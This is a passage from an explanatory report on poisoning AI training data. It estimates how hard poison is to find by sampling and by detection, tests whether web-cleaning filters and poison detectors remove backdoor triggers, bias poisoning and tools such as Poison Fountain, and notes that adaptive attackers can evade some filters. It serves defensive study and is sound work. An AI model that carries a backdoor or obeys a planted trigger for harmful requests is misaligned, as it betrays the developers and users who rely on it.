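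In these experiments, the poisoned batch would have looked harmless to a developer who checked it in an obvious way, by training a small model on it. Clarke and colleagues worked with fine-tuning sets and a small classifier, and it remains open how often the same thing would happen in a web corpus. Still, a developer can't assume that poison will show its effect when tested by itself.

### Reading a random sample

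Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data. The size of that advantage depends on how rare the poison is.

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. The chance that a randomly chosen document is poisoned is $p = 250/10^9$, or one in four million. A reader who samples $m$ documents sees at least one poisoned document with probability

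$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^m \approx 1 - e^{-pm}$$

For a 95% chance, the sample has to be

$$m \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} = \frac{3.0}{2.5 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 12 \text{ million documents}$$

Reading about 12 million documents at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. The readers would also have to recognise the poison on sight, which is easy when a page turns into random characters but hard when it contains a plausible falsehood.

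Finding one poisoned document would tell the developer that somebody had attacked the corpus, but 249 would remain. To cut the number to 100, at which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would have to read about 60% of the corpus.

Such rare material stayed in the public dataset LAION-5B for 21 months before it was reported. LAION released the list in March 2022, and in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of online services, reported the 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. By then, developers had trained widely used image generators on parts of the list. The links made up about one in five million, slightly rarer than the 250 documents in the example above, so an inspector would have had to sample about 15 million images at random for a 95% chance of including one.

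The Stanford researchers had a better idea of where to look than someone sampling images at random. They started with images that LAION's classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and checked them with PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash used to match images against databases of known abuse material. They also searched for images that closely resembled the matches, and child protection specialists verified the findings.

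Each of these steps relied on knowing in advance what to look for. Matching, like LAION's later comparison of hashes, would miss documents that an attacker had newly written. A search for similar items can find somewhat more, but it has to start from a known example. The specialists could also tell that an image was illegal by looking at it, whereas nothing in a plausible falsehood shows that it is false.

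### A million false alarms

A program can read the whole corpus. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are assumed figures, and good ones. With $k$ poisoned documents among $N$, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times k}{\text{TPR} \times k + \text{FPR} \times (N-k)}$$

The detector flags 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents and 0.001 × 999,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 clean ones. About one flag in 4,000 is right. The 99% has almost no influence on this result, because there are so few poisoned documents to catch. What matters is the false positive rate:

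| False positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 1 in 202,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in 41 |
| 0.000025% | 250 | 1 in 2 |

The top row is plausible, since Draganov and colleagues set one of their filters to a 5% false positive rate. For half its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one in four million clean documents. Confirming that rate would require testing it on many millions of documents known to be clean, and nobody can be sure that documents from the web are clean.

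Reviewing a million flags by hand, at a minute each, would take about eight person-years, which a large company could afford. A second detector would be cheaper. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, both would flag about 1,000 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones, so about one in five of those flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because if one detector wrongly flags a page of garbled product codes, another is likely to flag it too.

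### When discarding every flag is affordable

A developer who only wants a clean corpus doesn't have to know which flags are right. Deleting everything the detector flags would remove a million clean documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, and leave two or three poisoned ones. This is well worth doing for ordinary English web text, since developers already discard far more of it for other reasons. Even a 5% false positive rate might be tolerable.

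Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, because so little is enough. That seems too strict for the gibberish backdoor. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, and 100 didn't work. But the attacker can plant more. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches a share $t$ of the poison, the attacker has to plant $250/(1-t)$, which is 625 at 60% and 25,000 at 99%. So an imperfect filter still makes an attack harder, provided the attacker can't find a kind of poison that it misses.

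The bargain gets worse when the false alarms fall mostly on one kind of text. A detector's overall false positive rate is an average over all the groups of documents in the corpus:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_g s_g \times \text{FPR}_g$$

where $s_g$ is the share of the clean documents that belong to group $g$. Take a language with a million pages in the billion-document corpus. A detector that flagged every one of those pages and no others would have an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, exactly the figure that looked so cheap above, and deleting its flags would remove the language from the training set.

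Real detectors would make less absurd mistakes, but many of them look for unusual text, which includes text in rare languages and specialist notation. The quality rule that discarded good mathematics pages for having too few letters made this kind of mistake. Removing a few per cent of English news pages may hardly affect coverage, because other pages describe the same events. If there are only a few thousand good pages about a rare disease or in a small language, there may be nothing to replace the ones removed.

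Small collections have the advantage that people can check them. If an attacker put all 250 documents into a language with 200,000 pages, one page in 800 would be poisoned, and a random sample of about 2,400 pages would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned page. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate in that language would raise about 200 false alarms alongside 248 correct flags, few enough for reviewers to read in a day or so. If it instead flagged 40% of the clean pages, it would raise about 80,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 300 would be correct. A developer therefore needs to know the false positive rate for each language and subject separately, and needs reviewers who can read the language or know the subject.

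## Do the filters that clean web data remove poison?

Ordinary cleaning filters discard some planted text before anyone looks for poison. For Olmo 3, filtering by rules and language kept only about 15% of the extracted documents. If a filter removes poison and clean text at the same rate, an attacker has to plant more to get the same amount through, but the poisoned share of the corpus doesn't change. A filter lowers that share only if it removes poison at a higher rate than clean text, and developers did not design these filters to do that.

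### What the filters measure

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Most developers use some mix of the following filters:

| Filter | What it measures | Poison it might remove |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | How closely a page resembles text in a given language | Some strings of random characters |
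| Length and symbol rules | Number of words, length of lines, share of symbols | Garbled pages |
| Repetition rules | How much of a page consists of repeated lines or phrases | One message pasted over and over |
| Near-duplicate removal | How many word sequences two pages share | One page copied to many addresses |
| Learned quality classifier | How closely a page resembles examples labelled as good | Text written like the pages labelled as bad |

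None of these filters checks whether a statement is true or why somebody published it. A page that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can match a correct page in language, length and layout.

Penedo and colleagues chose their own filtering rules by experiment. They compared more than 50 statistics in a better and a worse version of an old crawl, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They then trained small language models on the filtered text and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most, so they would have rejected a rule that caught poison without raising the scores. One of the three removes pages on which repeated lines make up at least a tenth of the characters.

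Near-duplicate removal comes closest to catching an attack, because a spammer may post the same text in many places. For two documents, let $s$ be the number of five-word sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. The method Penedo and colleagues use matches the two documents with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This is about 5% when $s$ is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and more than 99.9% when it is 0.9. The method keeps one document at random from each group of matches, so it removes mass copies but does not favour the true version. If someone copies a long article and changes one sentence into a falsehood, the altered copy is as likely to survive as the original.

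### Resemblance to good text

Other filters use a learned classifier to judge the quality of a page. Running a large language model over trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute, so developers usually have one grade a sample of pages and train a much smaller model to predict the grades. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value to schoolchildren. They trained a small classifier on most of these scores, ran it over all of FineWeb in 6,000 GPU-hours, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

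The classifier in *DataComp-LM* (2024) is even simpler, scoring a page by its individual words and pairs of neighbouring words. The developers trained it with answers to instructions and popular explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. They then kept the top-scoring 10% of pages. Changing "lowers" to "raises" in a long page about a drug would hardly affect its score.

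The format of the examples also matters. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines odd cases from one such classifier and suggests that it may have learned to mark news articles as low quality because they don't look like questions and answers. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), these classifiers help by discarding poor pages, and the pages they keep don't especially resemble the good examples.

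Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style directly in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of an encyclopedia while preserving the information. The average score rose under all three classifiers they tested. About 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, failed in their original form but passed after the rewrite.

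When human annotators scored 100 of the documents using the instructions Llama had received, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. A clearly written page may be more educational, but that doesn't seem to fully explain Llama's scores. The gap is probably smaller for typical pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

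### Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits

Some people who object to AI companies' crawlers now deliberately serve them bad data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on one such project soon after it launched around the start of 2026. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Participating site owners forward crawlers' requests to the Poison Fountain service, which answers each with newly generated text or code that reads normally but contains errors. One code sample saves an empty value exactly when there is something to save. A sample news item covers a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros.

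A crawler tarpit is mainly meant to waste a crawler's time. It answers every request with a generated page full of links to more generated pages. The tarpit Nepenthes generates its text with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to what followed the preceding words in some sample text. Short stretches of the text look like English, but the page as a whole is meaningless. Iocaine, another tarpit, produces titles and links with no article.

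Reddit users disagree about whether training-data filters remove these tools' output. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 11 threads asserting that the output gets through and 16 expecting the filters to remove it. The study then tested this by running the output of all three tools through reproductions of four public curation pipelines.

Three annotators audited 322 of 2,000 responses collected from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They looked for invented programming functions, misuse of real ones, false factual claims and broken logic, and found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples.

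### Code that passes and text that depends on the pipeline

The code pipeline came from StarCoder2, an open family of programming models. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of raw code from GitHub, a difference that could be due to chance. The quality of the poisoned code was also about the same after filtering, and 65.2% of the audited samples that survived had defects.

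The pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files and files with strange formatting, and Poison Fountain's code has none of these faults. Nearly all of it (99.7%) is syntactically valid. It even refers to missing software packages less often (3.0% of the time) than The Stack, a large public collection of real code (10.0%).

This result is less alarming than it sounds, for two reasons. First, StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories, whereas Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers, so somebody would have to upload that code to a repository before it could enter StarCoder2's training data. Second, the audit covered only Poison Fountain's output. Ordinary GitHub code has bugs too, and without the same audit of that code, nobody can say how much worse the poisoned code is.

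Results for text varied much more. Zhang and colleagues used the pipelines behind FineWeb, the DataComp-LM corpus and C4, an older public corpus:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
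| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

English pages are a better baseline for the poisoned text than the raw crawl, because only 28.1% of the crawled pages are in English. Of the pages that pass the language filter, 33.2% survive FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survive C4's. By this comparison, FineWeb's filters remove Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages, but C4's do not.

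Even FineWeb's apparent success at removing Poison Fountain text has little to do with the errors in that text. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, and a single rule meant to catch garbled text accounts for 97.2% of the removals. The same rule removes nearly all real documentation. The text that FineWeb's pipeline kept was no cleaner, since 23 of the 27 audited samples were defective.

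The learned classifiers did no better. When Zhang and colleagues applied the DataComp-LM classifier on its own, it passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text and 89.7% of Iocaine's strings of titles and links, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The full DataComp-LM pipeline let almost none of this text through, but only because earlier rules removed it before the classifier ran.

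The pipelines removed most tarpit text, so ordinary filters do protect against this kind of nonsense. At most 6.7% of the Nepenthes or Iocaine pages passed any one pipeline, far below the rates at which real English pages passed FineWeb and C4.

That protection seems to depend on how a page is laid out. Pages from a blogger's tarpit, which also used a Markov chain, survived FineWeb's pipeline 69.1% of the time and C4's 63.6%. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tarpit's page format, filled it with nonsense from their own generator and varied one feature at a time. Survival under FineWeb ranged from 0% to 91.9%, although the text was equally nonsensical in every version.

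### Poison that is known to work

Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain harms a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested three published sets of poisoned data with demonstrated effects. One puts a backdoor in a film-review classifier, another makes a code-completion model suggest insecure code, and the third makes a chatbot obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. Each poisoned document has a clean counterpart, so the two can be compared directly.

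In every pipeline, the poisoned and clean documents survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. The poisoned reviews survived exactly as often as their clean counterparts. In some comparisons for the chatbot attack, the poisoned documents survived more often than the clean ones, partly because the attack replaces short refusals with full answers, which filters score as better text.

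The unusual trigger words in the reviews lowered survival by 3.4 points in a separate test that included a perplexity filter. The published pipelines omit that filter, and it would not have helped against Poison Fountain, because the service's poisoned text is more predictable to a language model than real web pages are. The median perplexity of the poisoned text was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb.

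These attacks target fine-tuning data and specialised models, so their documents would not normally go through a web pipeline. The comparison therefore can't be used to estimate how much poison an attacker could get into a corpus, but it is good evidence that the filters don't respond to poison as such. Graf and colleagues similarly found that planted comments survived filtering about as often as the originals.

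### Language models as checkers

A filter for errors would have to read for meaning, which language models can do. Zhang and colleagues gave six of them the instructions that the human annotators had used and compared their verdicts by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for luck. Two people who each marked two thirds of the documents as defective at random would agree on 56% of them. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

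$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The best of the six models, Kimi-K2, flagged 59.6% of the documents, the humans flagged 68.0%, and they agreed on 80%. Chance alone would give

$$p_e = 0.596 \times 0.680 + 0.404 \times 0.320 \approx 0.535$$

so kappa is (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) ≈ 0.57. The other models scored between 0.16 and 0.56. The three humans reached 0.92 among themselves on a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

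Three of the models estimated the overall defect rate fairly accurately, but they flagged different documents than the humans did. They were best at catching errors they could check from a single passage, such as an invented function or a false fact, and worse at catching broken logic and misused functions, which requires following the whole document.

Kimi-K2's figures also imply that it missed about 21% of the defective documents and flagged about 18% of the sound ones. If it did the same on ordinary web pages, it would wrongly flag about 180 million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. All six models were small or several months old by the time of the study, and stronger ones would probably do better. But a developer would have to run them over the whole corpus, and developers use small classifiers to avoid that cost.

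A simpler check on code performed worse. Zhang and colleagues listed the names used in half of The Stack, then looked up names from the other half. The check flagged 61.5% of these genuine names as invented because they were not on the list.

Some developers use language models to look for errors. *AutoData* (2026), which studies how to select training data, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to list factual errors in documents. The model was prompted to leave out anything it was unsure about, because false positives are worse than misses. This is sensible for ordinary cleaning, but it favours an attacker who writes plausible falsehoods. The prompt also excludes opinions, so a claim that one company's aircraft are better than another's would not count as an error.

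Even a perfect fact-checker could not tell sabotage from an honest mistake, and it would miss poison that contains no factual errors, such as text that plants a backdoor to make a model answer in German.

### What reached real archives

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl. They checked eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving output from these tools, and found stored output from three. The crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from these three addresses: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The archive held another 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but the researchers didn't count these because no Reddit post had disclosed the sites.

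If the six crawls were each as large as the one from August 2026, the 564 documents would be only about one page in 23 million. All of them came from sites run by the tools' own developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list had no record in Common Crawl.

There may be more poison that nobody can find. Poison Fountain writes a new document for each request, and every error the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. A search for a known error would therefore find only the document it came from. Text that does recur, such as software licences and the names of real functions, is just as common on clean pages.

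Pages in Common Crawl can still be filtered out before they reach a training set. FineWeb's releases included crawls only up to June 2025, when Nepenthes was already running but Poison Fountain did not yet exist. Two of those crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in total. Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb documents from these two crawls and found one of the 36 pages. Its text includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and the language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The time of capture matched Common Crawl's record to the second. In the reproduced pipeline, 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages survived, which would be about one of the 36, so the reproduction seems accurate.

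Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so its effect remains unknown. The figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments is a poor guide to that effect, because those documents all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next, which makes it more like untargeted poisoning. The damage from untargeted poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, so one page in millions would probably have no measurable effect.

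### What AI developers disclose

All four pipelines in the study are public, and the leading AI companies use their own. OpenAI mentions quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering of public datasets in its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, which it published under the EU's AI Act. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's training and safety testing, OpenAI refers to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports using several data cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification".

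These descriptions name the same broad kinds of filter that Zhang and colleagues tested, but they are too general to show whether the companies' versions would catch more poison. "Classification" could mean scoring text for educational style or using a model trained to recognise sabotage. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat their curation choices as trade secrets. Developers also have a security reason to keep them secret, because an attacker who knows a filter's exact rules can write text that passes it. The companies may well run detectors built specifically for poison, but outsiders cannot measure how well they work.

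## Can detectors built to find poison separate it from clean data?

Quality filters remove poison only by accident, but researchers have built detectors to find it. No program can measure an author's intentions, so each detector measures a trait its designers expect poison to have: an unusual position in a model's internal representations, an out-of-place word, a suspicious word count, or content that a language model flags. The detector works to the extent that poison has that trait.

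### Outliers inside the model

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers on the way to its answer. The list at a late layer, called the input's representation, mostly reflects whatever helps the network decide. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a trigger should show up strongly there, because in a poisoned training set the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their method has six steps:

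1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representation $R(x_i)$ of every example $x_i$ and compute their average $\bar{R}$.
3. Subtract the average from each representation and find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction, $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
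5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If the defender expects at most $m$ poisoned examples, the method removes $1.5m$ from each label.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Step 3 can find the poison because a second group of examples stretches the data in one direction. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with some label is poisoned, and the average clean and poisoned representations are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The poison then adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two averages. If this is large compared with the ordinary variance, $v$ points roughly along that line and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely when

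$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction.

With 5% poison, separation is guaranteed if the groups are about 11$\sigma$ apart, and at that distance the poison adds 5.7$\sigma^2$ to the variance. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the guarantee requires a distance of about 4,900$\sigma$. Separation could still work at a shorter distance, but poison that rare at 11$\sigma$ would add only 0.00003$\sigma^2$, which would hardly affect the direction $v$. A web corpus also has no labels by which to group the pages.

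The method did well under the conditions it was designed for. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small images in ten classes, after adding 250 mislabelled images with a small mark. In the eight attacks of this size that they highlight, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.8% of marked test images before the method was applied. The method removed all 250 poisoned images in four cases and left 57 in the worst. After retraining, the backdoor worked about as rarely as it does on a network trained on clean data. But step 5, as written, removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so it also removes at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset.

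When the representations of clean and poisoned images overlap, the same method can miss nearly all the poisoned ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) limited the search to the class that contained the 100 poisoned images, and the method flagged 135 images there. In most tests none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best test it found about half of the poisoned ones. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that write or analyse code.

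### Odd words, odd counts and a model as judge

ONION, a detector for text, looks for words that don't belong. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes, it uses a language model to measure the perplexity of the whole text, then measures it again with each word deleted in turn. If deleting a word makes the text much more predictable, someone may have inserted that word as a trigger. Defenders mostly use ONION on prompts to a finished model, but anyone can compute the same score for training text. This takes a lot of compute, since a 500-word page needs 501 measurements.

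Some backdoors are triggered by a particular sentence structure rather than a word. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that ONION does poorly against these because the trigger no longer shows up as a change in perplexity. A false statement written fluently also has no out-of-place word for ONION to detect.

A word-frequency detector flags examples containing words that appear far more often in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. It relies on the poison repeating some word and on the defender having a clean reference dataset of the same kind. On the web, new product names and slang would also set it off. A language model used as a judge relies instead on the problem being visible to someone reading a single example.

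When those assumptions hold, both detectors work very well. Draganov and colleagues ran them on a published backdoor dataset in which every poisoned example contained the same made-up word. Each detector caught all the poison. The frequency detector flagged no clean examples, and the judge flagged 6% of them, mostly because their content was objectionable for other reasons.

### A trigger is also a feature

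Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that any detector built to find poison must rest on an assumption, because a trigger is another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result tended to label pictures of other things as cats once someone added a hat. Yet the label on each altered training picture was correct, because the picture still showed a cat.

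Some triggers exist without any attacker. Placing a tennis ball in a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label an image "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

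Two developers could have identical datasets full of cats in hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because the photographer likes dressing up cats. A detector that receives only the data has to give both developers the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. A larger model or more computing power wouldn't help, because the datasets differ only in where they came from.

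An attacker who knows what existing defences assume can design poison that violates those assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that outlier detectors assume poisoned and clean examples have different representations, but an attacker can make the representations similar. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that training on poison doesn't improve a model's performance on clean examples, but correctly labelled poison can improve it.

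This is an argument from examples, and Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a formal version. Their detector receives $N$ training examples and has to decide whether all of them are clean or whether some come from a second, backdoored distribution. Its error $\alpha$ is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so random guessing gives 1/2. They also let it know the exact distribution of clean data, which no real developer does. If $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of different examples that could exist, and $\beta$ limits how much the clean and backdoored distributions may overlap, then guaranteeing an error of $\alpha$ against every possible attack takes at least roughly

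$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples when $|\mathcal{X}|$ is large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images, and $N$ would have to be around $10^{3699}$.

The theorem covers the worst case, so for every detector some combination of clean data and attack defeats it. A real attacker may not find that combination or may have no use for it. If clean and poisoned examples never overlap, $\beta$ is zero and the limit disappears. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios.

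Neither result rules out using information from outside the dataset. A saved copy of the original photographs would show that somebody had added hats, and a page's editing history can reveal changes to its text. A developer may also not care whether an attacker caused a problem, since a classifier that ignores everything else in an image when a tennis ball is present is faulty either way. But removing every strong feature would harm the model, because models need many features that appear in only a few examples.

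### Assuming that poison has to be strong

Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption that an attacker can't escape without weakening the attack, and chose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average score for the labelled answer on examples with some feature, when $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

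$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A model trained without the poison should rarely give the attacker's answer to a triggered input, but one trained with all of it usually should, so $g$ has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

To estimate feature strength, they trained 100,000 small models for each attack, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, and then removed the 10% of examples that seemed to contribute most to the strongest feature (20% for one attack). Across eight attacks, this defence raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the same comparison, spectral signatures left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or lower in three attacks, but brought it above 70% in the other five.

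For one attack, the defence's first estimate of strength was close to zero, because even half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on smaller samples, but they noticed the problem only because they knew which images were poisoned. The method also removes the 10% of images it ranks as most suspicious, even if none are poisoned. It requires training a model 100,000 times, which is not feasible for a large language model.

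*TraceGuard*, a method for filtering image-text data, starts from a similar idea and does not require training the model it protects. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction. Those examples should therefore share a feature, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated pictures.

TraceGuard uses public encoders, which are models that turn similar images or texts into similar lists of numbers. For example $i$ it finds the $k = 10$ examples with the most similar images, $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and measures how well their texts match its own:

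$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e(y_i) \cdot e(y_j)$$

Here $e(y_i)$ is the encoded text of example $i$. A picture of a dog with a caption about a ship gets a low score, because similar pictures have captions about dogs. There are five other measures, including the reverse comparison, the frequency of repeated phrases, and how much deleting a phrase improves the text's fit. No single measure works for every attack. Against one attack, the best measure caught only 28% of the poison. TraceGuard therefore ranks the examples in several ways, selects those near the top of several rankings, and uses the phrases they share to refine the selection. It also automatically determines how many examples to remove.

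Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best of the three other filters tested removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the set-ups. For one attack, TraceGuard cut the success rate to about 4%, while removing the same number of examples at random left it above 87%, so the smaller training set alone doesn't explain the drop.

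Some failures don't show in the average. In one attack, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison, but the remaining 9% was enough for the attack to succeed 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% before filtering. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked. Against one, the share of poison caught fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Against another, TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poison, but the disguise had already cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8% before any filtering. The second result supports the idea that hiding poison weakens it, but the first suggests that an attacker can sometimes still gain by hiding it.

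Two other tests matter more for web data. For one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four non-zero poisoning rates tested below 5%. When there was no poison, it still removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% in a mixed one, so a developer can't conclude from its flags that anybody attacked the data. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only on poisoned models and never report false positives on clean ones, so *TraceGuard* deserves credit for reporting these figures.

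### A hundred bad contributions among five thousand

Detectors did much worse on fine-tuning data from the public. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) examined poison that makes a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions contributed by other users. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean mathematics problems and answers, then tried three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge. Each of the three detectors ran on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. That cutoff roughly matched the share of poison in the data, which favoured the defender, who would not normally know how much to expect.

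Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a detector that flags nothing is right about 98% of the examples. Furukawa and Oprea instead report F1, which combines precision with recall, another name for the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing. One detector had a recall of 0.400 and a precision of 0.020. The plain average of the two is 0.21, but F1 is 0.038, which better reflects that 98% of the detector's flags were wrong.

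Five of the nine detector set-ups caught no poison. The best, CVDD run on the answers, caught 38.8% of the poison (its recall), and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision), for an F1 of 0.378. This is far better than chance, since flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02. The same detector found no poison when run on only the questions, so a defender also has to check the right part of each example.

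The judge assessed whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy. It caught 4% of the poisoned examples, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than chance. The poisoned examples were ordinary mathematics, each harmless by itself.

### Eleven defences against a faint bias

Draganov and colleagues gave some of their defenders far more information than a real one could have. Their poison was a set of short, ordinary-looking answers with a faint bias towards a chosen person, country or religion. They fine-tuned models on these answers after applying each of eleven defences:

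- As a control, they removed 10% of the examples at random.
- Two word-frequency filters compared the data with ordinary instruction data or, in the informed version, with a clean version of the same dataset.
- Two language-model judges looked for suspicious themes or, in the informed version, received a full description of the attack and its target.
- A language model paraphrased every answer.
- Four outlier detectors, including spectral signatures, used representations from a public text encoder.
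- A classifier learned from labelled examples of the very poison it had to find.

They then put 50 questions about favourite things to each model and counted how often it named the attacker's choice. Models trained on clean data almost never did. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model:

| Defence | Reagan | UK | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
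| Word frequency | 84% | 36% | 72% | 59% |
| Word frequency, informed | 84% | 34% | 68% | 57% |
| Judge | 62% | 34% | 74% | 47% |
| Judge, informed | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |
| Outlier detector: spectral signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| Outlier detector: activation clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| Outlier detector: isolation forest | 68% | 32% | 50% | 76% |
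| Outlier detector: SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
| Trained classifier | 56% | 36% | 34% | 0% |

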